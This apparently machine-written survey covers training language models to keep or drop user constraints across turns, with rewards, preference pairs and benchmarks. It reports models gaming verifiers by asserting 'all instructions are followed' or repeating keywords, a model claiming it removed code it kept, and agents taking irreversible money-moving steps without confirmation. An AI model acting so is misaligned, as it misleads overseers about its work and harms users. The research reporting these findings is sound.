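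After a bad lapse, all five candidates may break the constraint. At a compliance rate of 20%, at least one would follow it about 67% of the time, but at 5%, only about 23% of the time. Reversing the constraint wouldn't help when all five break it, because they don't differ on it. The developer can instead use a hidden reminder to get the better reply.

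## Reinforcement learning with checks on later replies

To make a preference pair, a developer keeps one reply that follows the constraint and one that breaks it, and discards the other samples. Reinforcement learning uses every sampled reply and needs only a score for each. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with DPO, which trains on preference pairs, using the same Tulu 3 model and the same single-turn prompts. The model scored 89.7 on IFEval after reinforcement learning and 79.7 after DPO. On IFBench, which uses kinds of constraint that were not in the training data, the scores were much closer, at 30.6 and 29.3.

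Those tests put the constraint in the only message. Training a model to keep constraints in later turns uses the same procedure but starts from a conversation instead of a single request.

### One group of sixteen replies

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares replies to the same history with one another:

1. Take a conversation up to its last user message.
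2. Have the current model write several replies, often 16.
3. Check each reply against the active constraints and give it a score.
4. Subtract the group's average score from each reply's score.
5. Make the replies above the average more probable and those below it less probable.
6. Move to other conversations and repeat with the updated model.

If reply $r_i$ has score $u_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \bar u}{s},$$

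where $\bar u$ is the average score of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of each update, training reduces

$$L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi_\theta(r_i \mid h)$$

for a group of $G$ replies.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to the question about noise in turn 4 of the heat pump conversation, and only four have fewer than 80 words. Those four score 1 and the other twelve score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so each short answer has an advantage of +1.68 and each long one has an advantage of −0.56. The word limit is in turn 1, so the model has to use that message to predict which answers will score well.

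If all 16 replies pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens less often with 16 replies than with five candidates for a preference pair. A model that keeps the limit 5% of the time produces at least one compliant reply in 56% of groups of 16, compared with 23% of groups of five.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a lot of weight. A single pass among 16 replies has an advantage of +3.75, almost four times that of a pass in an evenly split group. If the verifier passed that reply by mistake, the error has a large effect on training. *Rufus-Air* removed the division in a later stage that trained web search with an unreliable judge, and the model then did better at every matched evaluation.

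### Rufus-Air's adversarial conversations

*Rufus-Air*, which a team at Amazon published in September 2026, describes the eight stages of training an open model with 106 billion parameters. The fourth stage used reinforcement learning to teach the model to follow instructions, including continuing to follow them in later turns.

For the multi-turn data, one language model played the user and tried to make the assistant fail. It planned how the conversation would develop, kept adding instructions, revised earlier ones and introduced distractions. Different open-weight models played the assistant in different conversations, so that the data would not reflect only one model's style. Some conversations also had a system message that the user's later messages challenged.

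Each conversation came with a rubric for the last reply. In one conversation, the user mentioned a shellfish allergy in turn 1, so one item was whether the reply avoided dishes with shellfish. Programs checked the items that code can decide, and a language model judged the rest.

The developers then filtered the conversations in three ways:

| Filter | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Sanity | Overlong conversations, and some of those in which the assistant should decline the request |
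| Quality | Conversations in which a strong model failed the rubric in all four attempts |
| Difficulty | Conversations in which the model in training passed more than 80% of eight attempts |

The quality filter removes impossible tasks, but also many hard ones. If the strong model solves a task one time in ten, it will fail all four attempts about 66% of the time.

This left 13,000 conversations, averaging 6.1 turns and 2.7 rubric items each. The developers mixed them with 14,000 single-turn prompts, each with two to six constraints that a program can check. A reply earned a reward only if it satisfied every item. Training ran for 90 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 replies per prompt. It used about 23,000 prompts, less than one pass through the data.

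| Test | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, single-turn | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| IFBench, single-turn | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| AdvancedIF, single-turn and multi-turn | 45.5 | 62.9 |
| MultiChallenge, multi-turn | 31.1 | 55.8 |

The 24.7-point rise on MultiChallenge is one of the largest gains from any method in this field. But the model in training wrote only the last reply of each conversation. The earlier replies, and any lapses in them, came from other models, so this stage gave it no direct practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

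### Why the multi-turn data can't take all the credit

The developers trained the model on both datasets together and report no run with only one. The single-turn prompts taught the model to satisfy several constraints at once, which would also help in a conversation, so these results don't show how much of the gain would remain without the 13,000 conversations.

The score also rose by 10 points, to 65.8, over the four later stages, which trained tool use and general answer quality. MultiChallenge scores can therefore improve without further training on conversations built to test lasting constraints. The developers found that the earlier stage helped more after reasoning training than directly after SFT, and they suggest that a model has to reason about complex instructions before it can satisfy them.

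MultiChallenge itself covers much more than standing instructions. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, divided its 273 conversations into four categories:

| Category | Conversations | What the last reply has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | Obey a rule from turn 1 that the user said would last throughout |
| Inference memory | 113 | Use a relevant personal detail, such as a nut allergy |
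| Versioned editing | 41 | Revise the right earlier version of a document |
| Self-coherence | 50 | Remain consistent with the assistant's earlier replies |

In one instruction-retention example, the user is planning a children's film festival and rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18 for the whole conversation. Later messages never contradict the opening rule, so this category doesn't test how a model responds when the user withdraws a rule.

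If every conversation counts equally, a gain of 24.7 points corresponds to about 67 conversations. A 33-point rise in the success rate on the other three categories would account for the entire gain. *Rufus-Air* gives only the overall score, so it is also possible that the model improved greatly at keeping instructions.

The training data also resemble the test. To build the test, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had one model plan conversations and another act as a user who tried to make the assistant fail. Human annotators edited the results and kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed. The Amazon team screened its training data for phrases copied from the test, so leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement. But the model was trained on conversations built in much the same way, and might improve less on ordinary ones.

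The benchmark's judge is fairly reliable because it only has to answer one yes-or-no question about the last reply, such as whether any of the recipes contain nuts. Its answers agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% when a model judged from the whole conversation. Scale AI revised the questions and the judge on its public leaderboard in February 2026, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

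### Optional rubric items made replies longer

*Rufus-Air*'s rubrics list only what a reply must do. When the developers also included desirable but optional content, with about ten items per prompt, the model began to write long, repetitive replies to cover as many items as possible. When the rubrics listed only the necessary items, the average response shrank during training from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600.

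Optional items cause this because a longer reply is more likely to mention any given point. For the question about noise, the necessary items might be "answers the question" and "under 80 words". Suppose a developer adds eight optional ones, such as a decibel figure, a comparison with a refrigerator and advice on where to put the outdoor unit. If the reward is the share of items satisfied, a 200-word reply that covers everything except the word limit scores 0.9. A good 70-word reply that includes two of the optional points scores 0.4, so the training would teach the model to break the user's standing instruction.

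### All-or-nothing and partial rewards

A rubric without optional items can still reward a model for ignoring an earlier instruction. Suppose a reply has to satisfy five constraints, namely the 80-word limit from turn 1 and four others in the latest message. The model writes 16 replies:

| Replies | What they satisfy | All-or-nothing score | Advantage | Fraction satisfied | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
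| 4 | All five constraints | 1 | +1.68 | 1.0 | +1.37 |
| 8 | The four new constraints, not the word limit | 0 | −0.56 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | The word limit and two new constraints | 0 | −0.56 | 0.6 | −1.37 |

The all-or-nothing reward discourages the eight replies that broke the word limit. The fractional reward doesn't discourage them, and it strongly discourages the four that kept the limit but broke other constraints. If no reply had satisfied all five constraints, the fractional reward would favour the replies that broke the limit.

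The all-or-nothing reward, however, would give no signal in that case, and perfect replies become rare as constraints accumulate. This reward is also more sensitive to verifier errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 12% of compliant replies on each item, a perfect reply will pass a rubric of 2.7 items about 71% of the time, but a rubric of ten items only 28%. Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for individual constraints with adjustable weights. A developer could use such weights to make a standing instruction count more than the new constraints.

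He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these rewards directly in *AdvancedIF*. Their benchmark has 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. Of these, 736 are conversations that average 7.7 turns and test instructions carried over from earlier messages. A reply passes only if it satisfies the whole rubric. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with each reward and reported the following pass rates.

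| Reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System messages | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction satisfied | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The fractional reward appears to work best for multi-turn conversations, but its multi-turn score may be a mistake, because every other model in the paper scores higher on the single-turn part than on the multi-turn part. If someone accidentally swapped the two scores, the correct multi-turn score would be 49.8, slightly below the score before training. The last row also contains an error, since its three scores average 52.8, not 55.7. A swap wouldn't affect the fractional reward's average, so the evidence that the all-or-nothing reward works better overall is stronger than the evidence for any conclusion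 about multi-turn conversations.

With the all-or-nothing reward, the multi-turn score rose by 5.4 points and the single-turn score by 5.7. The model evidently became better at following instructions in general, with no sign of an extra gain in keeping to them across turns. Its MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, but with only 273 conversations, that difference could be due to chance.

### ImpRIF's partial rewards

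In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward a model for the share of constraints and rubric items that its last reply satisfies. The constraints take some reasoning to work out, such as a rule that applies only if a calculation gives a certain result. In some conversations, each user message adds a constraint that remains in force, and newer constraints take priority over older ones. In others, the constraints are in the system message. The full version of the reward also adds credit for sound reasoning and for beating a stronger model's answer.

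They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on MultiChallenge:

| Training | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.3 | 36.5 | 43.4 |
| SFT only | 38.6 | 44.3 | 55.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the fractional reward | 42.0 | 47.1 | 55.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the full reward | 43.1 | 48.2 | 57.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone did not raise the score at any size, while SFT raised it by 6 to 11 points. After SFT, the fractional reward alone added about 3 points to the two smaller models and nothing to the largest. The full reward added 3 to 5 points at every size. Each of these gains after SFT could be due to chance, but their consistent direction suggests a small benefit.

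Yang and colleagues think an untrained model seldom produces good reasoning that reinforcement learning can reward. Their SFT examples teach the model to work through the constraints in order, plan how to satisfy all of them and check the answer before giving it. Trained on 7,777 samples, the 32B model scored 54.1 on MultiChallenge with this kind of reasoning and 46.4 without it. Much of the gain may therefore come from teaching the model to list its constraints before it answers.

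This doesn't contradict the large gain in *Rufus-Air*, where the model had already been trained on nine million SFT examples and in reasoning. The difference between the two results also doesn't show that all-or-nothing rewards are better, because the models and data differ too.

Results on SysBench are more favourable to reinforcement learning alone. The stability score rose by 3 to 7 points, depending on model size, though better individual replies can also raise it.

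### Training the verifier

A developer has to choose a verifier and a way to combine its decisions. He et al. trained a verifier from Llama 4 Maverick, using human experts' decisions on whether replies met each rubric item. They first used SFT on about 5,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on about 14,000, rewarding the verifier for agreeing with the experts. Its F1 score, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.52 to 0.73, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

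They report that an untrained judge was easier to fool, but they give no benchmark scores for a model trained with it. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, supply such a comparison. Their method, VerIF, is unrelated to the VerIFY benchmark. It uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to judge style and content. Each side gives a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is their average. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 with three different judge models:

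| Judge model | Multi-IF, turn 3 | SysBench, fully compliant replies |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.3 | 33.2 |
| QwQ-32B, a large reasoning model | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| A 7B reasoning model | 49.0 | 42.7 |
| The same 7B model, trained on QwQ-32B's judgements | 52.7 | 49.5 |

Training the small judge on 130,000 examples recovered most of the difference on Multi-IF and over half of it on SysBench. Waiting for QwQ-32B took about 80% of each training step even with eight GPUs, while the trained small judge needed one GPU and less time. Checking constraints with programs alone gave a turn-3 score of only 46.0, probably because more than three-quarters of the constraints in the training data needed a judge model.

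Even a good verifier can miss ways of gaming the reward. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge. The researchers added two rubric items to every prompt, asking whether the reply was free of such remarks and whether it ended properly, and the problem disappeared.

Models can fool checking programs too. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a mathematics question came with required keywords, and the model repeated them over and over in bold instead of solving the problem. To address this, they used a reward model to check the general quality of any reply that passed the program. Replies above a quality threshold earned a bonus, and those below it lost half a point.

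### Does single-turn training help in later turns?

VerIF's training data consist of 22,000 single-turn requests in English, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. If training on constraints in single messages helps a model keep them across turns, its scores should fall less as a conversation continues.

Peng and colleagues trained two models and tested them on Multi-IF. The last column adjusts for the growing number of constraints, using the same rough calculation as for RPO.

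| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 3 expected without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 67.3 | 50.9 | 40.3 | 48.9 |
| Tulu 3 SFT with VerIF | 79.4 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 64.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.8 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 36.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with VerIF | 66.0 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 47.4 |

Single-turn training raised the turn-3 scores by 14 and 9 points, but the decline between turns 1 and 3 barely changed. The Tulu model lost 27.0 points before training and 25.4 after it, while the other model lost 23.1 and then 24.1. Tulu's turn-3 score was 82% of the estimate in the last column before training and 83% afterwards. For the other model, the figures were 89% and 88%.

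The models became better at following constraints in every turn, but neither better nor worse at keeping them. The lack of decline, like the higher *StateWise* score after single-turn training, is evidence against a strong version of the single-turn explanation. However, Tulu had already learned mostly from single-turn examples, so it may have had little ability to keep constraints left to lose.

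On SysBench, the share of fully compliant replies also rose, from 33.2% to 54.7% for Tulu and from 16.9% to 26.5% for the other model. The system message applies throughout each test conversation, so single-turn training can evidently improve compliance with a lasting instruction. But these totals don't show whether training reduced the decline in compliance from turn to turn.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared single-turn, multi-turn and mixed training data in otherwise similar runs. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Familiar" constraints come from IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, and "new" ones come from IFBench.

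| Training data | Single-turn test, familiar | Single-turn test, new | Multi-turn test, familiar | Multi-turn test, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1 | 45.9 | 85.2 | 71.7 |
| Multi-turn | 81.5 | 34.7 | 90.2 | 68.6 |
| Mixed | 86.6 | 54.8 | 89.5 | 72.9 |

Multi-turn training helped on the multi-turn test with familiar constraints but not with new ones, and it lowered both single-turn scores. The mixture of single-turn and multi-turn data worked well on every test, which supports the decision in *Rufus-Air* to train on both together.

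However, the multi-turn test doesn't measure whether a model keeps following an instruction in later replies. The user asks for something in the first message, gets an answer, and then asks the assistant to rewrite it under a constraint. Because the constraint is always in the latest message, the model has to refer back to its earlier answer but not to an earlier constraint.

Adding turns also barely improved reasoning in the basic-feedback experiments with Qwen2.5-3B. Extra turns help teach persistence only if the reward depends on something the model has to carry forward from earlier turns.

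### Using single-prompt answers as the target

Models often solve a task when they receive all the information in one prompt but fail when the user reveals it gradually. Some training methods use the model's own success in the easier setting to correct its behaviour in the harder one.

RLSTA, described in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), adds a second reward to the verifier's score. It merges everything the user has asked for into one prompt and measures how probable the new reply is under the base model, given that prompt. The measure adjusts for length so that long replies aren't penalized just for having more tokens. A reply gets a higher reward if it resembles what the model would have written without the earlier exchanges. The method selects training tasks on which the model is more accurate with the single prompt, because otherwise this reward would train it towards worse answers.

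*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without a reward. In its method, CCOPD, the model in training answers at the end of a conversation, and its teacher is a frozen copy that reads the full task in one prompt, much as in MAIGO. The method trains the model only on its final answer, because the model had incomplete information when it gave its earlier replies.

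Qwen3-8B was trained on 6,000 mathematics conversations to compare CCOPD with GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers. The figures are scores on tasks revealed gradually.

| Training | Mathematics | Average of five other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.8 |
| GRPO | 74.8 | 35.0 |
| CCOPD | 82.5 | 49.7 |

CCOPD also made the model less affected by earlier mistakes. When Lin and colleagues placed a wrong solution from the assistant before a complete mathematics problem, the original model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%. The same approach might help a model ignore an earlier reply that broke a word limit, but Lin and colleagues tested answers to tasks, not the form of replies.

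Both methods deal with a single task whose details the user reveals gradually. A standing instruction instead applies to a series of different requests, and the set of active constraints can change between them. Merging the user's first four messages about heat pumps into one prompt would combine four questions and include the expired request for French. The correct single prompt for turn 4 would contain only the question about noise and the 80-word limit.

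A developer could build that prompt from the list of active constraints and use it in place of the merged conversation. The target would then change whenever the user added or withdrew an instruction. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their training data leave out the corrections and changes of intent that occur in real conversations.

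## Withdrawn and one-off instructions, and the costs to other abilities

A model that learns from its training conversations that every instruction lasts would keep the 80-word limit in turn 4 of the heat pump conversation, but it would also limit the full account of the refrigerant in turn 5 to 80 words. Many benchmarks would not detect this error. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues keep every constraint in force until the end of the conversation, so a model that never dropped an instruction would lose no points. *SEQUOR* does replace constraints, but its scores measure how well models follow the new one, not whether they have dropped the old one.

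An evaluator therefore has to count three errors separately, because a badly flawed model can avoid any one of them.

| Error | In the heat pump conversation | A flawed model that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting an active constraint | 150 words in turn 2, 3 or 4 | One that never drops an instruction |
| Relapse after withdrawal | 60 words in turn 5 or 6 | One that reads only the latest message |
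| Carrying over a one-off instruction | French in turn 4 | One that reads only the latest message |

The last two errors look alike, but training that fixes one may not fix the other. A withdrawal is a message that the model can find in the history, whereas a one-off request lapses without any message, so the model has to judge its scope from the original wording.

### How StateWise builds and filters conversations

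*StateWise* trains models on conversations in which the user adds, amends and withdraws constraints. A script generates four to eight turns per conversation. The first turn sets one or two constraints and asks for a short piece of writing. Later turns include at least one withdrawal or amendment, and at most three constraints are active at once. Half of the conversations also include an unrelated request followed by a return to the task. Because the script makes these changes, it can compute which constraints are active or withdrawn at each turn without human labels. Training uses 12 kinds of constraint, such as capitals, word limits and a fixed closing phrase, and testing adds six more.

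Persistence is the share of active constraints that a reply satisfies, and the relapse rate is the share of withdrawn constraints that it still satisfies. A reply can satisfy a withdrawn constraint by accident, so the relapse rate covers only the kinds of constraint that the untrained model satisfies at most 10% of the time without being asked. This excludes forbidden-word constraints, which about 95% of ordinary replies satisfy.

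Training has three stages:

1. The model learns by SFT to follow constraints in single requests, to summarise a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn constraints, and to reply with the correct list in view.
2. The model writes its own list and reply at each turn of 2,400 new conversations, with four attempts per turn. A filter keeps an attempt only if the list is exactly right, the reply satisfies every active constraint, and it obeys no withdrawn one. The model then trains on the 9,920 turns that pass.
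3. The model trains by DPO on 931 preference pairs. In about 70% of them, the worse reply obeys a withdrawn constraint and the better one passes the whole filter. In the others, the worse reply breaks an active constraint.

Variant A4 has the first two stages, and A7 has all three. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of figures come from 300 conversations that include the six new kinds of constraint, and the last column comes from 240 conversations with only familiar kinds.

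| Variant | Training | Persistence | Relapse | Relapse, familiar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | 79.9 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| A1 | Single-turn constraints | 84.7 | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| A2 | Stage 1 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 28.1 |
| A9 | Stage 1, lists of active constraints only | 88.2 | 27.6 | 26.1 |
| A3 | Stages 1 and 2, no lists | 87.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 |
| A4 | Stages 1 and 2 | 85.3 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| A7 | All three stages | 83.4 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

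### Stating the constraints without obeying them

*StateWise* says that every supervised variant roughly doubled relapse on Llama, but this is true only of the four variants trained on conversations. Single-turn training raised relapse from 13.0% to 16.4%. Even this small rise doesn't fit the single-turn explanation well, because a model that had learned to treat instructions as one-off would drop old ones whether or not the user had withdrawn them, and so should relapse less.

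A4 wrote exactly the right list in 92% of turns with familiar constraints, but in only 51% when the test included new kinds. Its relapse rate was about the same in both cases, so errors in the list can't be the main cause of relapses. The model often listed a rule as withdrawn and then followed it. Asking the untrained model for such a list made its replies worse on every measure, and its lists were right 0.3% of the time.

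The near-doubling of A4's relapse rate is surprising because the training data contained withdrawn instructions, and the filter had removed the replies it caught relapsing. A shortage of withdrawn instructions therefore can't explain it. A general improvement in following constraints can't explain it either, because A4's persistence was only 7% higher than the original model's in relative terms, while its relapse rate was 89% higher. *StateWise* argues that SFT on filtered replies gives no signal against relapse, which explains why the rate didn't fall but hardly explains why it nearly doubled.

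The filter may have made it worse by ending a conversation as soon as all four attempts at a turn failed. Relapse was among the reasons in 887 of 1,323 such turns, so the hardest withdrawals never reached the training set. The trained model may also have followed each rule more consistently before its withdrawal, which would have left it more examples to copy. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, report that agents imitate their own earlier responses as if they were worked examples, and do so more strongly as the context grows.

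Other researchers have found similar gaps between having a rule and acting on it. In *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), coding agents followed 54% of the rules relevant to a task when given them in writing, compared with 32% when they had no rules. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) asked models whether a stored preference suited the situation. Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of unsuitable preferences on one benchmark, yet its replies scored 9.44 out of 10 for reflecting those same preferences. When models had to decide before answering, most errors began with a wrong decision, which the reply then followed. A4 fails after that step, since its list is often correct.

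### Persistence and relapse turn by turn

The untrained Llama satisfied 88.7% of active constraints at turn 1 and 65.3% at turn 8, losing three to five points at each step. Its score did not drop sharply at turn 2, which it would have done if the model treated instructions as one-off, although the later figures mix old constraints with newly added ones. Xu and colleagues found no decline at these lengths when they used fixed histories. In *StateWise* the model continues from its own replies, so the difference fits the idea that earlier lapses make later ones more likely.

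Training raised persistence by 4 to 9 points at every turn, so it reduced the 23-point drop between turns 1 and 8 by at most 5 points. Even this method, which was designed to make constraints last, mostly improved how well the model followed constraints at every turn and did little to slow the decline.

The original model's relapse rate stayed between 9% and 13%. At every turn, A4's rate was higher than the original model's and A7's was lower.

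### Preference pairs that lower relapse

The DPO stage took 59 update steps and 17 minutes on two GPUs. It cut relapse by 15 points on the larger test and 22 points on familiar constraints, while the accuracy of the lists barely changed. The researchers repeated the DPO stage from A4 with different preference pairs to find out which pairs mattered.

| Preference pairs | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
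| None (A4) | 85.3 | 24.6 |
| A7's pairs, half with the labels swapped | 84.9 | 24.2 |
| Active constraints only | 88.1 | 28.4 |
| Relapse only | 82.7 | 14.2 |
| Both kinds (A7) | 83.4 | 9.4 |

Preference pairs built only to stop a model from forgetting can also increase relapse. The pairs in the third row raised persistence by 2.8 points and relapse by 3.8 points.

DPO reduced relapse relative to A4 in every replication. It is less certain that the finished model relapses less than the original. In a second Llama run, the relapse rate was 9.7% for the finished model and 12.4% for the original, a difference that could be chance. With reworded instructions, the rates were 13.4% and 16.8%, a borderline difference. Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear improvement. Its rate was 23.0% originally, 22.0% after the supervised stages and 14.4% after DPO.

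### The cost, and averaging with the original model

A7's score on IFEval fell from 72.5 to 66.0, and its score at turn 3 of Multi-IF, where constraints only accumulate, fell from 40.0 to 33.6. Most of the loss came from the supervised stages, since A4 had already dropped to 66.7 on IFEval. In TurnWise's results, SFT also caused sizeable losses on IFEval and MMLU, but DPO did not. *StateWise* suggests mixing general instruction data into every stage but does not test this.

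It did test a remedy that needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original model's weights and $\theta_7$ for A7's, the blended model has weights

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_7 - \theta_0).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is the average of the two models' values. Conversation success in the table means that every reply satisfied all active constraints and none relapsed.

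| $\alpha$ | Persistence | Relapse | Conversation success | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 79.9 | 13.0 | 29.0 | 72.5 | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.5 | 15.2 | 41.3 | 70.6 | 40.7 |
| 0.75 | 85.7 | 12.5 | 39.7 | 68.6 | 37.4 |
| 1 (A7) | 83.4 | 9.4 | 37.0 | 66.0 | 33.6 |

The plain average has the best persistence and the most successful conversations, and it recovers most of the loss on IFEval, but it loses the reduction in relapse. Before the test, the researchers required an IFEval loss of no more than 2 points and relapse clearly below the original model's. Neither blend met both conditions. The average looks like the better choice for users who mostly complain of forgetting, and A7 for users who often change their minds.

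### Does a constraint still affect the reply?

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, measures the influence of a single constraint by comparing two versions of the prompt. One is intact. In the other, a neutral placeholder of the same length replaces the words that set constraint $c$. The effect of the constraint is

$$B_c = \Pr(r \text{ satisfies } c \mid h) - \Pr(r \text{ satisfies } c \mid h^{\circ c}),$$

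where $h^{\circ c}$ is the version with the placeholder. For a withdrawn constraint, a positive value means that the old text still affects the reply. The procedure samples pairs of replies until the estimate is clear enough, up to 30 pairs.

The placeholder keeps everything else in the same position. Zhu tested ten constraints with both this method and plain deletion, and the results of the two methods agreed no better than chance. Ten is a small sample, but an auditor running the deletion test on a dataset would be wise to use placeholders too.

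Zhu's experiments used 67 Python programming tasks, with prompts in Chinese. The user asks for a function, then requests several extra helper functions, which may be empty, and later cancels one of them by name. A program checks whether the finished code still contains the cancelled helper, which counts as a relapse. When a few unrelated requests came before the cancellation, Qwen3-8B's relapse rate was 1.1% if the user had asked for two helpers, 23.8% for five and 40.3% for eight. Relapses were already present at the turn of the cancellation, and the rate didn't grow over the following turns, much like the flat rate in *StateWise*. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 attempts each, so this simple form of the error may be largely confined to small models.

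In one reply, the model defined the cancelled helper beside the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". In another, it defined the function, described it as no longer needed, and told the user that it was gone. Such comments misled a human annotator, who missed four relapses that the program had caught. An evaluator should check the output itself and ignore the model's comments about it.

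These conversations contain only user messages, followed by a single reply. The model had no earlier code of its own to copy, so relapse can happen without imitation, though imitation may well add to it in ordinary conversations.

### Repairs at equal token budgets

Zhu compared repairs that need no training, under the same cap of 4,000 tokens and three attempts per task. A second experiment tested short reminders and allowed one reply per task. The two experiments have different starting rates, so figures can be compared only within the same experiment.

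| Experiment | Repair | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three attempts | Retry with a checker that ignores withdrawals | 25.0% |
| Up to three attempts | Retry with a report of any relapse | 2.5% |
| Up to three attempts | Replace the conversation with a list of active constraints | 0% |
| One attempt | None | 13.5% |
| One attempt | Irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| One attempt | Note that the user withdrew the request | 8.7% |
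| One attempt | Note to leave out that helper and any other unneeded ones | 4.7% |
| One attempt | Replace the conversation with a list of active constraints | 0% |

Most of the benefit in the first experiment came from a checker that accounted for the withdrawal. Replacing the conversation removed the remaining violations, but this is unsurprising because a model is unlikely to invent a function called `audit_log` when the name no longer appears in its input. In the one-attempt experiment, the replacement also raised the share of replies that could not be read as code from 0.2% to 6.0% and lowered the task score by 3.4 points. A more elaborate system that chose a different repair for each kind of violation did no better than plain retries with a report.

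*StateWise* tried a similar list with Llama but left the conversation in place and put the list before each user message. Relapse was 14.8%, no better than the original 13.0%. Removing the old text probably helps more than adding an accurate list beside it. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose to 38.0%. Zhu's one-sentence notes also named the withdrawn request, yet they lowered relapse, so developers should test a reminder's exact wording before relying on it.

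### One-off instructions in later replies

No published experiment seems to have measured how often models keep following a one-off instruction in later replies within the same conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* addresses a related problem by using a classifier to separate standing instructions from other messages. On 418 test messages, the classifier found 89% of the standing instructions, but 38% of the messages it selected were not standing instructions. The paper reports that adding an ordinary message to the stored list did little harm, but its score measures only obedience to the real standing instructions, so it would not penalize a reply that wrongly followed the extra message.

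The closest evidence concerns memory between conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, write notes for later, and then start new tasks with those notes. In one condition, the user said "you should prioritize speed here". The word "here" limits the request to that chore, but only 32 of 575 notes kept that limit. Depending on the model, a judge model classed 77% to 99% of the notes as standing goals. In another, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. With the resulting notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible steps without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of high-stakes tasks, compared with under 1% without memory.

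Careless note-taking only partly explains the unsafe actions. When Liang and colleagues supplied the original transcript instead of a note, the two main models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of tasks. This setup is closer to a conversation, where the model also sees the original words. One of the phrasings used, "you don't need to keep asking me", can reasonably be read as a lasting request, but the agents were wrong to extend it from deleting stale files to moving large sums of money.

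A minimal test within one conversation would use constraints that a program can check and that replies rarely satisfy by chance, such as French or capitals. The same questions would follow three openings:

- "Answer this one in French."
- "Answer in French from now on."
- No request about language.

The wording has to leave no doubt about how long an instruction applies. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how agents remember users' preferences, counts a message as setting a lasting rule only if a single sentence contains both a directive and a marker such as "from now on" or "always". The same criterion would work here. Each kind of constraint should appear with both lasting and one-off wording, for the same reason as in the training data.

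The tester would score the four or five replies after the first. The carry-over rate is the share in French after the one-off request, minus the share in French after no request. A second figure shows whether the model distinguishes the two instructions at all:

$$D = \Pr(\text{French} \mid \text{standing}) - \Pr(\text{French} \mid \text{one-off}).$$

Suppose training raises compliance with the standing request from 60% to 95% but also raises carry-over from 3% to 40%. A test of persistence alone would show a gain of 35 points, while $D$ would fall from 57 to 55. If none of 300 conversations shows carry-over, the true carry-over rate is probably below 1%.

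To help identify the cause, the tester could also replace the model's French reply with an English translation, leaving the request unchanged. If the carry-over disappears, the model was copying its own last answer. If it remains, the model has misjudged the scope of the request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives an example of such copying, in which Qwen3 wrote a programming tutorial and, when asked to reflect on its response, wrote another tutorial.

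### An acceptance test for the heat pump conversation

A developer can turn the six-turn conversation into a test for a newly trained model. The test needs about 800 versions of the conversation with different subjects and constraints, including kinds absent from the training data. The original and the trained model answer the same user messages, each continuing from its own replies. The developer sets the limits below before training. These limits are suggestions, and a product whose users often change their minds would need stricter limits on relapse.

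| What to measure | How | Block release if |
|---|---|---|
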